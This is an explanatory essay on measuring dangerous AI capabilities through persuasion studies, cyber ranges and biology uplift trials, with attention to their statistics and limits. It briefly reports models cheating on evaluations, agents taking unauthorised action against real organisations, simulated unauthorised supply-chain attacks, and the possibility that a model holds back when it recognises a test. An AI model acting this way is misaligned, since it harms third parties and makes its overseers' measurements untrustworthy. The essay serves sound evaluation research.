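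In real experiments, the size of the effect has depended on listeners' starting attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues ranked listeners from least to most in agreement at the start. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the ranking and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up, partly because listeners who already agreed had less room to move. In the *Science* study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that an AI with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would reach 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among that group. About 30% of such an AI's factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

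For the first part of the *Science* study, the researchers picked issues with moderate public support so that people had room to move in either direction. This makes statistical sense, but it means that the best-known scores come from questions on which opinion starts near the middle. In theory, opinion has the most room to move on a question where nearly everyone starts at zero, such as whether an AI should command the army. Those opinions might also be the hardest to move, which the existing scores don't measure.

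An average also doesn't show how the shift is distributed across listeners. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved 14 points, or that a fifth of the listeners moved 70 points and the rest didn't move at all. The second outcome would be much more useful to an AI trying to build a loyal following. Counting the people who change sides recovers some of this information. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. But this count ignores how far each person moved, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as much as a move from 5 to 95.

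The choice of comparison group also changes the score. Hackenburg and colleagues measure from a neutral chat. Researchers at Google DeepMind measure from printed arguments that already lean one way, so their baseline already includes some persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses a video unrelated to politics as its neutral condition and a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate as the human competitor. Beating a short video is much easier than beating a debating champion who has had weeks to prepare.

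### What ethics review allows

Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics committee. The Oxford Internet Institute's committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and every participant gave informed consent. Consent to take part does not require researchers to reveal everything in advance, so they could conceal whether a listener was talking to a human or an AI. Researchers who mislead participants are expected to debrief them afterwards by explaining what really happened.

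Google DeepMind's manipulation tests use deception much more heavily. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements that participants had to choose between. They also barred participants from leaving the browser window during the study so nobody could look up the charities. Afterwards, every participant watched a video, read an explanation of the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

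Researchers can't ethically set out to cause real harm. Akbulut and colleagues support this limit by citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. They point out that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative systems only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers therefore can't deliberately produce the harm that the law addresses, and they measure milder changes instead.

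The gap is wider for a takeover. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve an experiment in which an AI tried to talk an army officer into disobeying orders, or an engineer into handing over passwords, if the person believed the situation was real. Cyber testers can let an AI carry out a whole attack on a copy of a network, but there is no equivalent copy of a person on which to test persuasion.

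### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich broke several of these rules on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts without telling anyone that an AI had written them. For some replies, a second AI first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

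*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, reports that replies tailored to the poster's personal details earned a delta 18% of the time, untailored replies 17%, and replies by a model trained on the forum's own successful comments 9%. Human commenters earned one 3% of the time.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement, among others. The instructions given to the profiling AI, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had consented and that the AI did not need to worry about ethics.

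A university ethics committee that had seen the plan beforehand called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they reported that the university had already investigated the matter and formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit then threatened legal action and said it had banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its committee would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities in advance.

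The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The first argument has some force, because paid participants know that researchers are watching them, and a paid survey can't show how people behave when they think they are talking to a stranger online. But critics quoted by Retraction Watch said that the deception was itself harmful and that it damaged a forum that depends on its members trusting each other.

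The breach did not produce a clean measurement either. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posts were later deleted. They compared the AI with ordinary comments on the forum and did not randomly assign posters to human or AI replies. A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point, but it does not measure how far their opinion moved. Everyone who posted there had also invited counterarguments, which few targets of a real campaign do.

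### Substitutes, and what each one loses

Researchers who stay within the rules can replace the harm, the listener or the whole situation.

The simplest substitute for measuring harm is to measure a real action, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition. Real people make the choice, but little is at stake.

Researchers can test more dangerous topics when the stakes are invented. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a policy, split imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Some then talked with the AI, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards that argued for one option. Participants could then commit to their choice by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or staking some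 of their bonus on it.

Compared with the cards, the AI moved people most on investments, less on policy and least on health. In one of the health tests, it strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single score from British volunteers may therefore be a poor measure of how persuasive an AI is elsewhere or on another subject.

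The same experiments measured both how often an AI used manipulative techniques and how well it succeeded. When the researchers told the AI to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its messages on policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful in most tests. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind, but the researchers did not vary them separately, so the results can't show that they made the AI less persuasive.

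Using an AI to play the person being persuaded removes the ethical problem, because nobody can be harmed, and it costs little. But the experiment is meant to find out whether a real person would change her mind, and a simulation gives only a prediction of that. The persuader may also behave differently. In DeepMind's runs, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

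Games let testers score deception and manipulation within fixed rules. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, for example, scores AIs for deceptive, manipulative and power-seeking behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues object that games and staged contests between an attacker and a defender leave out the open-ended, high-stakes situations in which people come to harm. A game can show that a model will deceive when the game rewards deception, but not whether it could deceive a particular person.

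Researchers can also test a model's persuasiveness on old conversations. OpenAI did this with a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, so it did not experiment on the forum's users. The people who wrote the posts never read the AI's arguments, so someone else has to judge whether the arguments would have convinced them.

### What a single paid conversation leaves out

An AI that talks to someone every day for a year may affect her very differently from one that talks to her for 14 minutes. Many participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments returned for several conversations, but each conversation within a study was about a different issue. Repeated conversations on one subject might have a cumulative effect, merely offset the fading of earlier effects, or make people tired of the argument. *Talk2AI* (2026) is an early attempt to collect evidence on this, with 770 Italian adults who each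 talked with an AI in four separate waves. That is still far less contact than the months of daily conversation that companion apps already offer.

An experiment measures only the difference between two large groups. It can't show what any one participant would have thought without the conversation, so it is a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade a particular person. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but people paid about £12 an hour to answer online surveys differ from senior officials in many ways. In the *Science* study, tailoring arguments to the listener added little, which is evidence against the idea that an AI could find the perfect argument for a given target. But the models in that test had only the person's initial opinion, a short written explanation of it and a few facts such as age and party, which is far less information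 than an assistant could get from years of someone's email.

The persuaders and listeners in these studies were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. An AI arguing against a general's old friends would be at a disadvantage for that reason, though one that had advised the general for years might benefit from the same kind of trust.

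Nobody knows how quickly these effects shrink as people have to risk or give up more to act. In the first petition experiment, an AI conversation raised donations by 8 pence on average and by 12 pence when the bonus was between £2 and £4. The second effect is larger in pence, but not clearly larger as a share of the bonus. No experiment has involved anything close to breaking the law, losing a job or taking up arms, which a takeover by persuasion would require of at least some people.

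The AI must also reach its targets. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on websites and messaging services to keep some targets out of reach. The petition researchers found that all eight of their strategies won similar numbers of signatures, and concluded that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. But participants in the *Science* study stayed for seven rounds on average, though they could have left after two with their full fee. Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, and an AI they consult this way would not need to get past any identity check.

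Finally, each listener in these experiments heard only one persuader. In an election or a struggle for power, the other side would respond, perhaps with an equally capable AI, and the two effects might largely cancel out. Warnings may also reduce the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning helped protect participants who read it before talking with an AI that tried to change their views. Labelling a message as written by AI has not reduced its effect in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. An AI would probably shift attitudes less once people knew it was trying to take power than it does when listeners are unwarned and hear no opposing side.

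## Cyber ranges: what a completed attack measures

Cyber testers build a simulated network, let an AI attack it, record how far the AI gets, then reset the network and start again.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag task, a puzzle of the kind that security specialists solve in competitions. Testers hide a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, inside a simulated system, and the AI has to break in to read it. A program then checks whether the AI's answer matches the flag. This takes almost no effort, so testers can run the same task many times.

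The test also needs no control group, because the success rate for finding a hidden flag is zero without an attacker, whereas opinions can change without any attempt at persuasion. The AI's whole score therefore counts as its own work, unless it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts, so staff also read the transcripts before publishing a result.

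AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 suit someone technical with little security training, 25 suit a person with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. No model could complete a task at the top level before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on tasks at that level 73% of the time.

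A real intrusion takes many actions across many machines, and AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test the whole sequence. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The AI starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Testers report the average number of steps the AI reaches and the share of runs in which it finishes the attack. The steps take unequal amounts of work. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

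Restoring the network gives every run the same starting point. Persuasion researchers can't make a person forget the case for a policy, so they need a new listener or a new topic for each measurement. The cyber tester's advantage depends on isolating the test from the outside world, which can fail. In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its tests, which had internet access, had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

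### Results on "The Last Ones"

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results for models from OpenAI's GPT-4o onwards. The table combines these results with reports from AISI and from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. Except for GPT-4o, the completion counts are for runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

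| Model | Released or reported | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 (10 million tokens) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
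| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, second figure | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

GPT-5.5 has two figures because the sources disagree. Anterola and colleagues report 2 of 10 and list OpenAI's system card for the model (the safety document released with it) among their sources. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives 3 of 10 in its May report, without saying whether it repeated the runs. Mythos Preview has two rows because AISI tested two versions. Anterola and colleagues merge them, pairing the later version's six completions with what seems to be the earlier version's average of 22 steps.

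CAISI reports that by July 2026 the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best results among publicly released closed models were 6 and 7 completions in 10 runs.

The completion rate stayed at zero while the average number of steps rose from 1.7 to 16, then jumped within a few months. Arithmetic may explain much of this. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so Anterola and colleagues model its chance of success as the product of the chances at each stage. If, as a simplification, every one of the 32 steps had the same chance q, then

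chance of completing the attack = q³²

When the AI's success rate at each step (q) is 91%, it finishes 5% of its attacks, and when q is 98%, it finishes 52%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap in completed attacks. A persuasion shift doesn't depend on completing a chain of steps. A forecaster who extrapolates linearly from completion rates will tend to predict cyber capability too late. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning.

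### What ten runs can establish

A model that succeeds in 2 of 10 runs has an observed success rate of 20%, but its true rate, the one that thousands of runs would reveal, could be quite different. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, finds the two ends separately. For the lower end, it looks for the rate p at which a result of 2 or more successes would be a fluke with a chance of only 2.5%:

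1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025

If a model succeeds in two of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to about 56%. These limits are the rates at which the chance of a result at least as high as two, for the lower limit, or at least as low as two, for the upper limit, is 2.5%.

The intervals for GPT-5.5's two figures overlap almost entirely, so the disagreement between the sources matters little in practice. The gap between Mythos Preview's 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5's 3 of 10 is also weaker evidence than it looks that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

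Failures need the same caution. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Opus 4.6 below 5% because it finished none of its ten runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. They propose that enhanced safeguards should start once the lower end of a model's interval rises above zero, with the number of runs fixed in advance. Under the exact method, a single success is enough to raise it above zero, so whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50.

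More runs would narrow the intervals cheaply. Sixty successes in 100 runs would give an interval of about 50% to 70%. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500.

Extra runs on a cyber range show how a model's results vary on one network, but they can't remove the uncertainty about how it would perform on an organisation's own network. Statistically, a range is a sample of one target. The persuasion experiments are stronger here because they spread conversations across many listeners and issues, so their intervals cover some of the variation between targets, which a cyber range's interval omits.

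### Why testers fix the token budget

A token budget limits how much work a model can do before testers stop it, which keeps tests affordable. According to AISI, these limits used to make little difference, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens only added cost. Recent models' results keep improving as the budget rises.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues record 0 completions in 15 older runs of Opus 4.5, but AISI gave the model 100 million tokens in only five of those runs and stopped the other ten at 10 million. Those ten failures are almost no evidence of whether Opus 4.5 could finish, so the table counts only the five runs with the larger budget.

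If testers gave one model 10 million tokens and another 100 million, the second could complete the attack more often only because it had longer to work. To compare models, testers therefore have to give them all the same token budget and the same supporting software, since better tools can also raise a score.

A fixed token budget makes the comparison fair, but it can understate what every model can do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's single tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so the choice of budget affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI found that the trend in the length of cyber task that models can complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Changing the budget can therefore change a forecast of when cyber capability will reach a given level, even if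 the models stay the same. AISI recommends reporting a curve of results across budgets instead of a single score.

Runs with the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. AISI estimates that a run costing $85 with Opus 4.6 costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run.

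A takeover threshold for cyber would need to state a computing budget, which for a misaligned AI would be whatever computing power it could obtain. Persuasion also depends on resources. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters once the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. Nobody has a principled way to decide how many tokens in a network attack correspond to a 14-minute conversation.

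### When a test runs out

The best models now score about 93% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. Anterola and colleagues reject it as an indicator of risk because it is saturated.

A cyber test separates models poorly once they solve nearly all of its tasks. CAISI combines cyber tests on a scale that draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Each 400-point increase on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That increase raises a score of 50% to 91%, but it raises a score of 93% only to about 99%, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide.

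CAISI's scale gives several cyber benchmarks a shared unit. If persuasion and biology tests were added, the software would still return a number for each model, but the simplest form of the method assumes that all the tests reflect one underlying ability. That is fairly plausible for different kinds of hacking but doubtful for hacking and persuasion together. The number would also reflect the difficulty of tasks rather than nearness to takeover.

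The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own single tasks are also nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. In its May report, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept this low limit partly because success rates without it were too high to measure a trend.

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports the newest result, on the hardest of these ranges. It simulates a company with stronger security and, unlike "The Last Ones", has no deliberately planted route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two Astra models from OpenAI solved it in every completed run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which gives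 an interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI counts only completed runs, so the model's success rate across all the runs AISI started could be lower.

AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to withstand every model released in 2026. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to build and was beaten the first time AISI used it. Its success rate can't distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a stronger model, because neither could score above 12 out of 12, though the range could still be used to compare their speed and cost. Its results also don't continue the trend from "The Last Ones".

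### Defenders and real networks

AISI points out that a model loses nothing by setting off alarms in "The Last Ones", a network without defenders. If a security team had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a model that finishes 6 runs in 10 would finish about 1 in 10. A model that learned to work quietly might do much better, but we can't tell which models are quiet from a test without defenders.

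Zero Energy reproduces some of the conditions of a real company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range ran automated protection software on its machines but had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. Some Windows security features were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The simulated company had no real users or outdated systems, and it used no cloud services, although most organisations depend on them.

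Some of these differences may make the range harder to attack than a real network. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But the centre said that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better supporting software, a larger budget or human help might improve them.

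A run on Zero Energy succeeds once the model gains administrative control of the company's research systems, so the result doesn't measure how long the model could keep that control, and a takeover would require keeping it.

### The value of the target and the choice to attack

A completed attack counts the same however important the target is. "The Last Ones" simulates an ordinary corporate network, and taking over one small company would bring an AI no closer to governing a country. AISI's range "Cooling Tower" is more relevant to that concern because it focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, and the later version completed it in 3 of 10 runs. AISI cautions that the earlier failure doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking machinery, because the model got stuck in the office-computer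 part of the range.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many developers' cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to empirical evidence. Sceptics of Mythos Preview make a related argument, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that scores don't translate directly into harm, but it is poor evidence that the models lack the skill, because AISI tests them with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the public uses versions with them on.

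Testing an AI's propensity to attack requires a different experiment, in which an attack is possible but nobody has asked for one. AISI published such a test in September 2026 and found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain (the outside code and suppliers that organisations rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Its results on Zero Energy could not have shown this, because attacking was the assigned task.

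## Biology tests and uplift trials: what added human success measures

Biology testers can't rehearse a complete attack as cyber testers do, because that would require making a biological weapon. Instead, they test what an AI knows or run uplift trials on related, legal work. They report uplift as either the difference or the ratio between participants' success rates with and without the AI. Both measures depend on the participants as well as the AI, and on what the control group may use instead.

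### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, built it with the Center for AI Safety. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or AI has to pick out all the correct ones. The virologists who provided the human baseline had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues.

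The virologists scored 22.1% on average. Anterola and colleagues put the 2026 frontier at about 52%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card.

Specialists score so low partly because one wrong choice loses the whole question. Suppose, as a simplification, that every question has six statements and that someone judges each one correctly with the same chance r. The chance of getting the question right is then r⁶. The experts' score of 22% corresponds to an r of about 78%, and the AI's score of 52% to about 90%. On that assumption, the AI scores more than twice as high as the experts but judges individual statements correctly only about 12 percentage points more often.

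A score of 52% is good evidence that an AI answers this kind of question better than specialists working alone with limited time. It doesn't show that the AI could do the laboratory work. A novice using the same AI might also get worse answers, because the test questions already contain the relevant details in technical language, and a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention. The novice may also not recognise a wrong answer.

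Published scores for the same model can differ too. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at about 42%, while Anthropic reports 48.3%. Anthropic tests several versions of each model and publishes the highest score, which may explain some of the gap. Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. On two related tests, SecureBio found that some models declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions but did very well on the rest. Their raw scores therefore reflect both their knowledge and how often they refuse.

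The best models still miss over 40% of the VCT's questions, so the test is not saturated, but it has lost one of its main uses. METR (2026), in a post by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial described next, explains that companies could once cite benchmarks on which AI did worse than experts as a reason to rule out serious risk. AI now beats the experts on most of these tests, and a high score does not show how much an AI helps anyone in practice.

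### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest attempt to answer that question is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (February 2026). The research group Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory of materials that included irrelevant ones.

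The trial randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to a control group. The AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The control group had only the internet. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

The researchers had declared in advance that their main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one of the successful people in the control group had been in the AI group instead, the AI group would have had five successes and the control group four.

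In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

### How a null result and a positive estimate fit together

A null result means that a trial did not detect an effect, and a small trial can easily miss a real one. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 1.42.

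The pooled estimate uses more information because many people finished only one or two of the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect on each task partly from that task's results and partly from the results of the others. Results from a task that many people completed can therefore help estimate the effect on a task that almost nobody completed. The two figures also measure different things, and finishing three difficult tasks is much rarer than finishing one.

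Other results point in the same direction as the pooled estimate. In the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the stage.

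The pooled estimate of 1.42 still deserves less weight than a result on an outcome declared in advance, because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Their model also leaves about a 14% chance that AI gives no help or makes things worse. A reasonable reading is that mid-2025 AI probably helped novices a little with lab work but is unlikely to have multiplied their success by three or more.

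That conclusion applies to old models and to people who were not yet good at using AI. The AI group started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. METR points out that trials like this measure a model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it, so they may understate what skilled users could achieve.

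The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests two such trials a year, each testing several models, to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### The same novices at a computer

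Zhang and colleagues tested people without much biology experience on questions and design problems they could do at a computer. Some participants had up to 13 hours for a single task. The AI models were of the same generation as those in Hong and colleagues' trial, and the control group again had the internet without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

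The trial was small and less strict. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with a science background mostly did one task each. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. But the interval lies so far above 1 that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Similar models multiplied success by about four in on-screen tests but by about 1.4 in a laboratory, because on a screen the AI's answer can be the finished product. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had their help, so a novice who copied the answer would have done well. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when it is going wrong.

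### Trials with planners and experts

In the earliest well-known trial, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared teams that planned biological attacks with and without the chatbots of the time. They reported the results in *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, written for the research organisation RAND. According to Anterola and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly.

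In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) describes an extra team that RAND added because some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Its members had a lot of experience with language models and were good at reading the research literature, and they scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. RAND's null result therefore reflected the chatbots' refusals as well as their knowledge, whereas later trials mostly ran with the safeguards off.

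Anthropic began running its own trials with its models' safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), it was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported such a trial by mid-2025. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded.

Anterola and colleagues describe a separate series of trials in which experts wrote a laboratory protocol, a detailed set of instructions for producing a virus. Experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as many points as the control group. With Opus 4.5, in late 2025, the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Graders judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

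Anthropic's April 2026 system card also shows the reversal in the number of critical failures, meaning mistakes that would each make the whole procedure fail. Graders checked for 18 of them and found an average of 5.6 in protocols written with Opus 4.5, 6.6 in those written with Opus 4.6, and 4.3 in those written with Mythos Preview. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 working hours over four days instead of three. Anterola and colleagues think the dip could be noise, but they also raise the possibility that a model may hold back when it recognises a test.

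Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, describes a test in which five three-person teams each wrote a plan for a biological catastrophe. Every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise, six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists did better than all three teams led by specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. These results suggest that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge in written designs. They don't give an uplift ratio, because every team had AI and the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

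### Why these ratios have no common scale

| Source | People helped | AI models | What counted as success | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Planning teams | Chatbots available by 2024 | Viability of a written plan | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Mid-2025 | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | Novices | Mid-2025 | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
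| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Novices | Mid-2025 | Finishing a typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Anterola and colleagues, on Opus 4 | Experts | May 2025 | Points for a written protocol | 1.82 (no interval) |
| Anterola and colleagues, on Opus 4.5 | Experts | November 2025 | Points for a written protocol | 1.97 (no interval) |

The ratios in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that AI helps experts more than novices in a laboratory. A ratio of 1.97 means graders gave nearly twice as many points, whereas a ratio of 1.42 means more people succeeded. Points can double without anyone succeeding. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, no participant wrote a complete protocol, and a protocol with four critical failures still fails, just as one with seven does.

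Even if every trial counted successes, the ratio would depend on how well people do without help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the success rate from 2% to 6% for novices and from 60% to 80% for experts. The novices' rate triples while the experts' rises by only a third, but the novices gain 4 percentage points and the experts gain 20. Which group AI helped more depends on whether we divide or subtract, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Because 60% of experts succeed unaided, their ratio can't exceed 1.67, so a threshold of 2 would make sense for novices but be impossible for experts to reach.

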